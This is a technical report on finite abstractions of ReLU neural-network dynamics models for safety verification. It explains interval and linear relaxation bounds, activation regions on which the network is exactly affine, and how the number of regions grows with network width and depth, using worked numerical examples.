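# Finite abstractions of ReLU dynamics models built on activation regions instead of grids

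## How does a finite model stand in for a learned dynamics model?

A finite abstraction is a graph with finitely many nodes that represents a system with infinitely many states, so that a computer can answer questions about the system by searching the graph. Engineers use these graphs to prove, for example, that a robot starting from any permitted state will never hit an obstacle. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines rather than testing them on sample cases. The technique is harder to apply when the model of the system is a neural network, which engineers train on recorded motion when they have no equations they trust.

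Such a network is a dynamics model, a function f that takes a system's current state x and predicts its state one discrete time step later, x' = f(x). The state is a list of n numbers. In *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, ten Voorde (2024) used neural networks to model a pendulum hinged on a moving cart. The state of that system has n = 4 numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pendulum. Applying f repeatedly from a starting state x₀ gives a trajectory x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)) and so on.

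A safety question is whether any trajectory from a given set of starting states ever enters a set of unsafe states. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) addresses a richer version called reach-avoid, in which the trajectory must also reach a goal set without leaving a given domain. Simulation cannot settle either question, because even a million simulated trajectories leave the starting states between them unchecked.

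The networks in this report use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units, called neurons, with affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector.

### What a proof on the graph gives

A finite abstraction divides the region of interest into finitely many cells that cover it without overlapping. The cells are usually polytopes, which are bounded regions, such as triangles or boxes, defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each cell becomes a node in a graph, and an arrow from cell P to cell Q means that some state in P may move into Q in one step.

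To be sound, the abstraction must contain the arrow P → Q whenever some x in P has f(x) in Q, but it may contain extra arrows. Trajectories may leave the region, so Reed and colleagues add a node for everything outside it, treat that node as unsafe, and make its only arrow point to itself.

A safety proof on a sound graph also holds for f. For any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, …, soundness guarantees an arrow from the cell containing each state to the cell containing the next, so these cells form a path in the graph. If the trajectory entered the unsafe set, the path would enter a cell that overlaps the unsafe set. So if no path from a starting cell reaches such a cell, no trajectory that begins in a starting cell reaches an unsafe state. Because the graph is finite, a search that visits each node at most once can check this.

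Finding a path into an unsafe cell does not prove that the model is unsafe. The path may be spurious, either because consecutive arrows start from different points in the same cell or because some arrow matches no real transition, so there may be no single trajectory that follows it. A graph with an arrow from every cell to every other is sound, but it cannot prove safety because every unsafe cell is reachable. Nearly all the work in this field aims to reduce the number of superfluous arrows while keeping the computation manageable.

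### Boxes, and a bound on each

The cells usually form a grid. The 2022 definition in *Taming Reachability Analysis* divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals and takes every combination of intervals as one cell, so the cells are boxes that do not depend on f.

The arrows are the hard part, because the exact image f(B) of a box B under a network can have an awkward shape. Verifiers instead compute an enclosure, a box guaranteed to contain f(B). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used tool, which takes a network and an input box and returns certified lower and upper bounds on every output. One then draws an arrow from B to every box that the enclosure touches. Since the enclosure contains every true successor, the graph is sound. The larger the enclosure is relative to f(B), the more superfluous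 arrows the graph can have.

A network small enough to work by hand shows the size of the problem. Let

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [0, 1].

Up to x = 0.5 the second neuron is off and f(x) = 1.5x. Beyond that point it is on, and f(x) = 1.5x − 3(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x. The graph of f is a tent with its peak of 0.75 at x = 0.5. Cut [0, 1] into five boxes and bound f on each with interval arithmetic, the simplest method, which replaces every number in the network with a range and computes with the ranges:

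| Box | True image | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] |
| [0.2, 0.4] | [0.3, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.6] |
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.6, 0.75] | [0.3, 0.9] |
| [0.6, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.6] | [0, 0.9] |
| [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0.6] |

In the middle box, the first neuron outputs a value in [0.4, 0.6], which contributes [0.6, 0.9] after multiplication by 1.5. The second neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and outputs a value in [0, 0.1], which contributes [−0.3, 0]. Adding the ranges gives [0.3, 0.9], which is too wide because it treats the two neurons as independent when both depend on the same x. The upper end needs x = 0.6 in the first neuron and x ≤ 0.5 in the second, and the lower end needs x = 0.4 in the first and x = 0.6 in the second, so no single x can produce either end.

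*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that an affine layer with weights W turns a range with half-width r into one with half-width |W|r. The absolute value adds up the contributions of all inputs regardless of sign, so two inputs that should cancel widen the range instead.

The kink at 0.5 is therefore only part of the problem. On [0.6, 0.8] no neuron switches and f is a straight line, yet the enclosure is three times as wide as the true image. A finer grid does not fix this, because any box of width w to the right of 0.5 has an image 1.5w wide and an interval enclosure 4.5w wide. On every grid, the enclosure spans about three times as many boxes as the true image does.

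Suppose we want to check that a trajectory starting in the middle box never reaches [0.8, 1]. This is true because f never exceeds 0.75. (For drawing arrows, each box includes its left end and excludes its right end, except the last, which includes both.) In the graph built from the true images, the middle box has one arrow, to [0.6, 0.8]. From there the arrows lead back to the second, third and fourth boxes but never to the fifth, so the graph proves that the trajectory is safe. In the graph built with interval arithmetic, the middle box has an arrow directly to [0.8, 1], so the search reports a violation that cannot happen.

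It also has an arrow to itself, although every state in it leaves in one step. Such false loops block proofs that a trajectory eventually reaches a target. Reed and colleagues encountered them in a three-variable system whose dynamics they had learned from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Uncertainty in the slow-moving variables gave cells arrows to themselves, so Reed and colleagues could not prove that trajectories reach the goal. With the known equations, the same check succeeded from the whole space.

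### Tighter bounds

Better methods pass linear expressions in x through the network, instead of the ranges used in interval arithmetic. They need to approximate only when a neuron switches between off and on inside the box. No neuron switches inside [0.6, 0.8], so the expressions combine exactly to 1.5 − 1.5x, and the enclosure is the true range [0.3, 0.6].

The triangle relaxation replaces such a neuron's kinked graph with the smallest triangle that contains it. For the second neuron of the tent on [0.4, 0.6], with output y, the triangle is given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 0.5 and y ≤ 0.5(x − 0.4). Finding the largest and smallest values of 1.5x − 3y under these inequalities is a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities and can be solved quickly. The maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5 and y = 0, and the minimum is 0.6, along the whole upper edge of the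 triangle. The triangle relaxation therefore gives the true image, [0.6, 0.75].

Faster verifiers simplify further. The method Li and colleagues describe keeps only one lower line, y ≥ α(x − 0.5), with a slope α anywhere from 0 to 1. On this box, α = 0 and α = 1 both give an upper bound of 0.9, while α = 0.5 gives the exact 0.75, so the bound depends on the choice of slope even in a two-neuron network.

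The tent is an easy case, with one switching neuron and one input. When several neurons switch inside a box, the triangle relaxation can lose precision again because it gives each neuron its own triangle. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. Its output is always zero, but the triangles allow one neuron to be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5. With two inputs, a single switching neuron can be enough to lose precision. The larger of two numbers in [0, 1] is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation bounds it by 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs gets exact triangle bounds on every box, so rewriting the network does not help in that case.

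Splitting the box always helps. Cutting [0.4, 0.6] at 0.5 leaves the second neuron off throughout the left half and on throughout the right half, so the linear expressions are exact on both. Li and colleagues' verifier automatically halves any box whose bound is too loose to decide the question, and processes tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. It cuts at the midpoint of a side, which need not be where the network bends, though on the tent the midpoint happened to be the kink.

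### A published framework

In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), from Weiming Xiang's group at Augusta University, apply the full abstraction procedure to learned dynamics models. They start from a trained network x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)), where u is an external input with known limits, and build a set of cells and a table of zeros and ones that records which cell can lead to which.

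The cells are boxes of unequal size, smaller where sampled trajectories are dense. The procedure runs the network from random starting points, draws one box around the region of interest, and repeatedly halves the box with the longest side. It keeps the two halves only if the cut raises the Shannon entropy of the partition, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, by more than a set threshold, where pᵢ is the share of samples in cell i. For a given cell, an even split of its samples adds the most entropy, and a cut that leaves them all on one side adds none. Areas with many samples therefore end up in small boxes, while empty areas are not divided further. To find the transitions, the procedure passes each cell through a reachability tool, which computes a set enclosing all possible outputs, and records a transition to every cell that set intersects.

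The test cases come from a public data set of human handwriting motions. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 20 ReLU neurons on two shapes. They used 20 simulated trajectories to build the partitions, which had 28 cells for one shape and 27 for the other. The resulting graphs were small enough that they could immediately check statements such as "some path from the starting cell leads to cell 12".

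One step of the framework is not sound in the sense defined above. A cell may have an arrow to itself only because the model moves a short distance per step, and these loops can prevent proofs about later behavior. Yang and colleagues delete a loop when no sampled trajectory stays in the cell for more than a set number of steps, 100 in their examples. This does not affect safety proofs, because removing a loop never changes which cells a path can reach. It can affect claims about what must happen next. For example, they verify that every path from the starting cell goes to cell 25 in the next step. If the procedure removed a loop at the starting cell, the model's state could stay there for a step even though the graph has no such move. Deleting loops therefore relies on a finite sample of trajectories, the kind of evidence that abstraction was supposed to replace.

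A proof about the network f carries over to the physical system it imitates only if we know a bound ε on its prediction error. Yang and colleagues widen the output set by ε in every direction and keep a conclusion about the real system only when the widened set still fits inside the target cell. A follow-up, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024), replaces the single network with many small ones, one per cell.

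### The count

A grid with k boxes per axis in n dimensions has kⁿ boxes. At ten per axis, a two-variable system such as handwriting on a page needs 100 boxes, ten Voorde's four-variable cart-pendulum needs 10,000, and a six-variable system needs a million. Halving the side of every box, the standard response to loose bounds, multiplies the count by 2ⁿ. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls discrete abstractions "prone to combinatorial explosions in complexity" and lists this among the limits on their practical use.

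Reed and colleagues built a coarse abstraction of a six-variable system directly in six dimensions. After 3,064 seconds, they had confirmed that trajectories stay inside the domain, but they could prove arrival at the goal only for states that were already there. When they first compressed the same system to two variables, they proved arrival from the entire compressed space in less time. Their largest example, a robot steering by distance readings, has 26 variables, and a grid with ten intervals per variable would have 10²⁶ boxes.

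Unequal boxes like those of Yang and colleagues slow the growth in the number of cells by concentrating cells where trajectories go. But their placement ignores where the network bends, which is where linear bounds introduce approximation error. The tent is exactly a straight line on either side of 0.5. Every ReLU network is likewise made of pieces on which it is exactly affine. In higher dimensions, the borders between these pieces mostly run at a slant, so axis-parallel boxes cannot follow them. The abstraction could instead use the network's own pieces as its cells.

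## Why is a ReLU network exactly affine on each activation region?

The tent network's graph is a straight line on either side of 0.5 because neither of its neurons switches on or off there. In any ReLU network, as long as the same neurons stay on and the rest stay off, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero. The network is then a composition of affine maps, which is itself affine.

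An activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off at a given input. A neuron is on when the input to its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it has finitely many activation regions.

### Multiplying out the layers

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and constant vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃, called biases. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the numbers that the neurons of the two hidden layers receive, we have

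z₁ = W₁x + b₁

z₂ = W₂·ReLU(z₁) + b₂

f(x) = W₃·ReLU(z₂) + b₃

Now fix an activation pattern. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, and let D₂ be the same for the second. An "on" neuron returns its input, which is the same as multiplying by 1, and an "off" neuron returns zero. So for every x in the region, ReLU(z₁) = D₁z₁ and ReLU(z₂) = D₂z₂. These are equalities, with no error term. Substituting them gives

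f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

which multiplies out to f(x) = Cx + d, where

C = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

d = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each further layer adds another W and another D to the product. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), which presents a tool for analysing learned control systems, appends a constant 1 to every layer's vector so that each affine map becomes a single matrix and one product gives both C and d.

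In practice, C and d can be computed without forming the D matrices. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that C is the Jacobian of the network, the matrix of its partial derivatives, at any point inside the region. Standard deep-learning software can compute this matrix automatically from one input x inside the region, and then d = f(x) − Cx.

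### One half-space per neuron

The formula holds only inside the region, so building an abstraction also requires the region's shape. The input to a neuron in the first hidden layer is w·x + b, where w is its row of W₁. The neuron is on where w·x + b > 0, which is one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and off on the other side and on the hyperplane. Either state therefore restricts x to a half-space.

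For the second hidden layer, the same substitution gives

z₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂)

This is affine in x too, so each neuron again contributes a half-space. But its coefficients contain D₁, so they depend on which first-layer neurons are on. The border of such a neuron is therefore straight within each first-layer region but can bend where it crosses into another. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these borders bent hyperplanes. They show that, except for a negligible set of weights, a border can bend only where it meets the border of a neuron in an earlier layer.

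*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a small network with such a bend. The input to one neuron in its second hidden layer simplifies to x₂ − ReLU(x₁). Where x₁ is negative, the input is x₂, so the border is the horizontal axis. Where x₁ is positive, the input is x₂ − x₁, so the border is the diagonal x₂ = x₁. The border turns by 45 degrees at the origin, which lies on the line x₁ = 0 where the earlier neuron switches.

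The activation region is the intersection of N half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron, so it is a convex polyhedron. The borders bend, but only on the edges between regions, so each region is still convex.

The inequalities describe exactly the inputs with the assumed pattern, even though we computed the second layer's half-spaces by assuming a pattern for the first layer. Stargalla and colleagues show this by working through the layers in order. The first layer's inputs do not depend on any assumption, so for any x that satisfies the inequalities, that layer's neurons are in their assumed states. The first layer's real output is then the one we used to compute the second layer's inputs, so the second layer's neurons are in their assumed states as well, and so on to the last layer. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states the result for the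 whole network at once. The graph of the network is the projection of a union of polyhedra, one for each of the 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, and many of these polyhedra may be empty.

### Seven regions by hand

Consider a dynamics model with two state variables and one hidden layer of three neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and with the next state

f(x) = (h₁ − 0.5h₃, h₂ − 0.5h₃).

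The neurons switch on the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and divide the rest of the plane into six unbounded pieces:

| Pattern (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Region | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (x₁, x₂) |
| on, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5) |
| on, off, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (x₁, 0) |
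| on, off, on | x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) |
| off, on, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (0, x₂) |
| off, on, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5) |
| off, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) |

Some rows have only two inequalities because the third follows from them. In the last row, for instance, two numbers that are at most 0 cannot add up to more than 1, so h₃ is off.

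The eighth pattern, (off, off, on), is missing because it would need x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1 all at once. A linear program detects this by maximizing x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0. The maximum is 0, which is less than 1, so the polyhedron is empty. In deeper networks, many more patterns can be impossible. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built a toy network with six hidden neurons, which gives 64 conceivable patterns, and found 22 regions.

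Three of the seven maps show how differently one network can act on neighbouring regions. W₁ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with b₁ = (0, 0, −1), and W₂ has rows (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, 1, −0.5), with b₂ = 0.

For the activation pattern (on, on, off), the diagonal of D₁ is (1, 1, 0), so C = W₂D₁W₁ is the identity matrix and d = (0, 0). The network therefore maps every state in the triangle to itself.

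On the region (off, off, off), D₁ is the zero matrix, so C and d are both zero and the model sends this quadrant to the origin in one step. In general, the output is constant on any region where a whole layer is off, because nothing after that layer depends on x.

On the region (on, on, on), D₁ is the identity matrix, so C = W₂W₁ has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and d = W₂b₁ = (0.5, 0.5). C is singular, and the two coordinates of f(x) always add up to 1, so f maps this unbounded region into the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. It sends each state to the nearest point on that line. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (1.8, 1.6) both go to (0.6, 0.4).

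### States on a border

The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is also where h₃ switches, and papers differ on which region a border state belongs to. Vincent and Schwager count a neuron whose input is exactly zero as off, as in the table above. Sudjianto and colleagues count it as on. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both, and Hanin and Rolnick leave border points out of every region.

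Whether we count a neuron with zero input as on or off does not change the value of f, because the neuron outputs zero whether we multiply by 1 or by 0. The affine maps on the two sides of a border therefore agree on the border. In the example, crossing from (on, on, off) to (on, on, on) changes f by −0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in each coordinate, which is zero on x₁ + x₂ = 1. Vincent and Schwager use this to replace every > with ≥ and treat regions as closed polyhedra, which include their borders.

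Whether zero counts as on or off does matter for a finite abstraction. The model maps every state in (on, on, on) with |x₁ − x₂| < 1 exactly onto the border between that region and the triangle. These states produce an arrow to the triangle if zero counts as off, and an arrow from the region to itself if zero counts as on. Closed cells produce both arrows, which is sound but adds one unnecessary arrow. Open cells produce neither, so the graph omits a transition of the model.

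### Activation regions and linear regions

Two neighbouring activation regions can have the same C and d. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine map, so it may contain several activation regions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region, but its two neurons swap states at zero, which gives different activation patterns on either side.

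Network designers use this pair to pass a number unchanged through a layer of ReLUs, and the example network of Stargalla and colleagues contains such a pair. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes ReLU(x₂ − ReLU(x₁)) − x₂. This function is 0 where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, −x₁ where x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0, and −x₂ everywhere else. The last piece spans 225 degrees around the origin, so it is not convex. The neurons divide it into three convex activation regions with the same affine map.

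Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in use and listed which ones 22 earlier papers adopted. Some of those papers use more than one. On the example network, the definitions give four different counts:

| What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| The same, without regions that have no area | 5 |
| A convex piece, using as few pieces as possible | 4 |
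| A largest open connected set on which f is affine | 3 |
| A largest closed connected set with area on which f is affine | 3 |
| All inputs with the same affine map, connected or not | 3 |

The two regions without area are halves of the line x₂ = 0, where both neurons of the carrying pair receive an input of exactly zero. For any network, the count never rises from one row of the table to the next.

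These distinctions have caused errors in published work. Stargalla and colleagues describe a 2022 algorithm that aims to count the largest closed connected sets on which the network is affine by merging activation regions that touch and have the same map. Such a set need not be a union of activation regions, because it can continue along a thin slice through another piece. In the example network, the closed piece with the map −x₁ includes the half-line x₁ = x₂ < 0, which runs through the middle of an activation region with the map −x₂, because the two maps agree there. Merging whole activation regions therefore cannot produce that piece. If the algorithm merges only full-dimensional regions that share a border of dimension n − 1, it correctly counts the largest open connected sets. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, a tool for proving that nonlinear systems are stable,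 define "activation regions" as the largest open connected sets on which the network is affine. That definition gives three regions here, one of them not convex, but their algorithm moves from one convex polyhedron to the next by crossing neurons' borders.

An abstraction should use closed activation regions with nonzero area as its cells, mainly because they are convex. A linear program can test whether a convex polyhedron is empty or whether its image meets another one, but the 225-degree piece would have to be split before any such test. An activation region can also be computed directly from the weights and one activation pattern. Finding a linear region requires checking whether neighbouring activation regions have the same affine map, which rounding errors make unreliable. Regions without area can safely be dropped because each lies on the border of a region with area, whose affine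 map also holds there.

Using activation regions as cells may produce more cells than the function needs, five instead of three in this case. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are very similar. The exceptions to watch for are carrying pairs and layers that are entirely off.

### Which networks qualify

The derivation used only the fact that each ReLU is affine once its state is fixed, so it extends well beyond plain ReLU layers.

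Many dynamics models predict the change in the state instead of the next state, so that f(x) = x + g(x) for a ReLU network g. Adding x introduces no new neuron, so f has the same regions as g. On each region, C = I + C_g, where C_g is the matrix of g there. Skip connections between hidden layers, however, change the inputs to later neurons and therefore where those neurons switch. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) extends the half-space formulas to such networks. In one of its comparisons, which used randomly initialised networks with six layers of five neurons, 50 networks without skip connections had 117.7 regions on average and 50 networks with three skip connections had 206.8.

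Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero, so the diagonal entries are 1 and α rather than 1 and 0 (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018). Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, is affine once the pattern also records which number is largest. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation, including "hard" tanh, a straight line clipped at both ends. According to *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025), convolution and mean-pooling are simply affine, and so is batch normalisation (a rescaling of a layer's values) once training ends and its scaling factors are fixed.

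A control input u, such as a motor torque, becomes an extra input dimension. On each region the model is then f(x, u) = Cx + Bu + d, where B is the part of the matrix that multiplies u. Vincent and Schwager trained a network on a pendulum driven by a torque and found 217 regions, which are polyhedra in three dimensions: angle, angular speed and torque. Two torques applied in the same state can therefore fall into different regions, so the regions do not directly give cells of the state space.

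This complication disappears when the input comes from another network. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) notes that continuous piecewise-linear functions remain piecewise linear when we compose them, add them or stack their outputs. A dynamics network chained with a ReLU controller is therefore one larger ReLU network whose only input is the state.

Vincent and Schwager apply this to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. One network predicts the downsampled camera image from the aircraft's state, another computes a rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the next state. The state consists of two numbers, the sideways distance from the centre line and the heading error, so the regions are polygons in the plane. The image has many more numbers, but it is an intermediate layer, so its size doesn't affect the dimension of the regions.

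Joining T copies of the dynamics model f end to end gives a ReLU network that predicts T steps ahead. This network has T times as many hidden neurons as f, and it is also exactly affine on each of its own activation regions.

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid are not piecewise affine. The slope of tanh changes from point to point, so no fixed diagonal matrix can replace it on any region, however small. Networks that multiply two state-dependent quantities, as the gates of some recurrent networks do, also lack this property because the product of two affine functions is generally quadratic.

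One can replace a smooth activation with a piecewise-linear approximation and track the error. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) does this for a wide class of activations and adapts the approximation to the network, whereas earlier methods often fixed it in advance. The polyhedra then describe the approximating network, so an abstraction that is sound for the original network must widen the image of every cell by the error bound, and its images are no longer exact.

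## How does the number of regions grow with network size?

When the cells are activation regions, the size of the abstraction is the number of regions. The upper bound of 2ᴺ activation patterns for N hidden neurons is too loose for planning. At N = 40 it is about a trillion, while a network with two state variables and one layer of 40 neurons has at most 821 regions. The actual number depends on the number of state variables n, how the neurons are divided into layers, and the weights.

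### One layer

With one hidden layer, no border bends, so counting regions means counting the pieces into which N hyperplanes cut the space. When n = 2 the hyperplanes are lines, and we can count by drawing them one at a time. Suppose no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The m-th line crosses each of the m − 1 earlier lines once, and these crossings cut it into m pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the m-th line adds m regions. Starting from one undivided plane, N lines give

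1 + (1 + 2 + … + N) = 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. Three lines give 7, as in the three-neuron example, and 20 lines give 211.

The argument carries over to n dimensions. The other N − 1 hyperplanes cut a new hyperplane into pieces, and counting those pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer. Writing R(N, n) for the number of regions, we get R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), which has the solution

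R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that no arrangement of N hyperplanes has more regions. Arrangements reach this number exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position, the n-dimensional version of "no two parallel, no three through a point". Random weights put them in general position with probability one. For a single layer, then, the formula gives the actual count for almost every network as well as the maximum.

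If the number of neurons N is at most the number of state variables n, the formula gives 2ᴺ. If N is much larger than n, the last term dominates and the count is close to Nⁿ/n!. With 64 neurons and four state variables, the exact value is 679,121 and the approximation is 699,051.

### Folding

Adding layers can greatly increase the number of regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by comparing a layer to folding a sheet of paper. If a layer maps two parts of the input space to the same outputs, every border that later layers create among those outputs appears in both parts.

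The tent function shows how this works. With its peak raised to 1, it becomes t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which climbs from 0 to 1 on the left half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the right half. Because t maps each half onto the whole of [0, 1], applying it a second time produces a complete tent over each half, which makes four straight pieces. After k applications there are 2ᵏ pieces, from only 2k neurons.

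A layer with more neurons can fold its input more times. Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima (2025) wrote out the 2014 construction layer by layer in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU*. The first of p neurons computes ReLU(px), the i-th computes ReLU(2px − 2(i − 1)) for i ≥ 2, and the next layer adds them with alternating signs. For p = 3, the result is 3x on the first third of [0, 1], 2 − 3x on the second and 3x − 2 on the last, so each third is mapped onto the whole interval. With n inputs, each input gets its own p neurons. The unit cube then divides into pⁿ small cubes, and the layer maps each of them onto the whole unit cube.

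In a ReLU network with two inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, the first layer can use ten neurons per input to form 10² = 100 small squares, each mapped onto the unit square. The second layer's neurons can define 20 lines in general position, with all their crossings inside the unit square, which divide it into 211 regions. Each small square contains a copy of these regions, so some choice of weights gives at least 100 × 211 = 21,100 regions.

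The same network can have at most 211 × 211 = 44,521 regions. Its first layer makes at most 211 regions. Inside each, the borders of the 20 second-layer neurons are straight lines, so they divide it into at most 211 parts. The same 40 neurons in a single layer make at most 821 regions, so here depth can raise the maximum by a factor between 26 and 54.

For L layers of equal width w, the upper limit on the number of regions grows like w to the power L·n when n stays fixed, so the worst case is exponential in depth. Nakahara and colleagues proved that networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can still have exponentially many regions in depth, although they need more width or depth to have as many as ordinary networks.

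### Where the narrow layer sits

The product of per-layer counts often overestimates the number of regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives a tighter bound by tracking how many dimensions each layer's output can vary in. In a region where only k neurons of the first layer are on, that layer's output varies in at most k dimensions. If k = 1, the second layer's borders are all parallel there, so 20 second-layer neurons cut the region into at most 21 strips. If k = 0, later layers cannot cut the region.

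Suppose a network with two inputs has a first layer of three neurons and a second layer of 20. The first layer's three lines divide the input plane into seven regions. The network can have the most regions when all three neurons are on inside the triangle, two are on in each region across a side, and one is on in each region across a corner. The second layer can then split each of the four regions with at least two neurons on into at most 211 parts, and each of the other three into at most 21, for a total of at most 4 × 211 + 3 × 21 = 907. With the layers in the opposite order, the limit is 211 × 7 = 1,477.

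For a network with layer widths w₁, …, w_L, the number of regions is at most the sum of the products C(w₁, j₁)·…·C(w_L, j_L). Each jₗ takes whole-number values from 0 up to the smallest of the input dimension n, the width wₗ and the differences wᵢ − jᵢ for the earlier layers i. Narrow early layers shrink the range of every later index, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. They also counted the regions of small trained digit classifiers exactly and found that the counts varied with layer widths in a similar way to the bound.

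Their formula also implies that if n is at least the total number of neurons, a single layer can have more regions than any deep network with the same number of neurons split into equal layers. Dynamics models usually have few state variables and many neurons, so depth raises their worst-case number of regions.

### Why typical networks stay far below the limit

The folding constructions need carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that the high region count survives a sufficiently small change in the weights, because every region has some volume. A random network therefore has a nonzero chance of reaching that count, though the chance may be minute. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives an example of a change that is too large. It starts with a known network that produces a sawtooth with 2ᵐ teeth from 3m + 4 neurons, and most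 of the teeth disappear when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the weights and biases.

For ordinary random networks, the average number of regions along a line segment through the input space is provably proportional to the segment's length times the total number of neurons. The formula does not depend on the number of layers.

Let z(x) be the weighted sum that reaches a neuron before it adds its bias b, with x moving along a line. The neuron switches where z(x) = −b. A switch falls between x and x + dx only if −b lies between z(x) and z(x + dx), a range about |z′(x)|·dx wide. If the probability density of the bias never exceeds C_bias, the chance of a switch there is at most C_bias·|z′(x)|·dx. If the average slope is at most C_grad, the neuron switches at most C_bias·C_grad times per unit length on average. Each switch starts a new region, so N neurons add at most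 C_bias·C_grad·N regions per unit length on average, wherever in the network they sit.

Depth can affect the number of regions only through the slope. A sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth on [0, 1] has slopes of magnitude about 2ᵏ⁺¹, and a later neuron can switch between active and inactive on each one. The neuron can also switch many times if z oscillates within a narrow range and the bias lies in that range. Random initialisation is unlikely to produce either arrangement.

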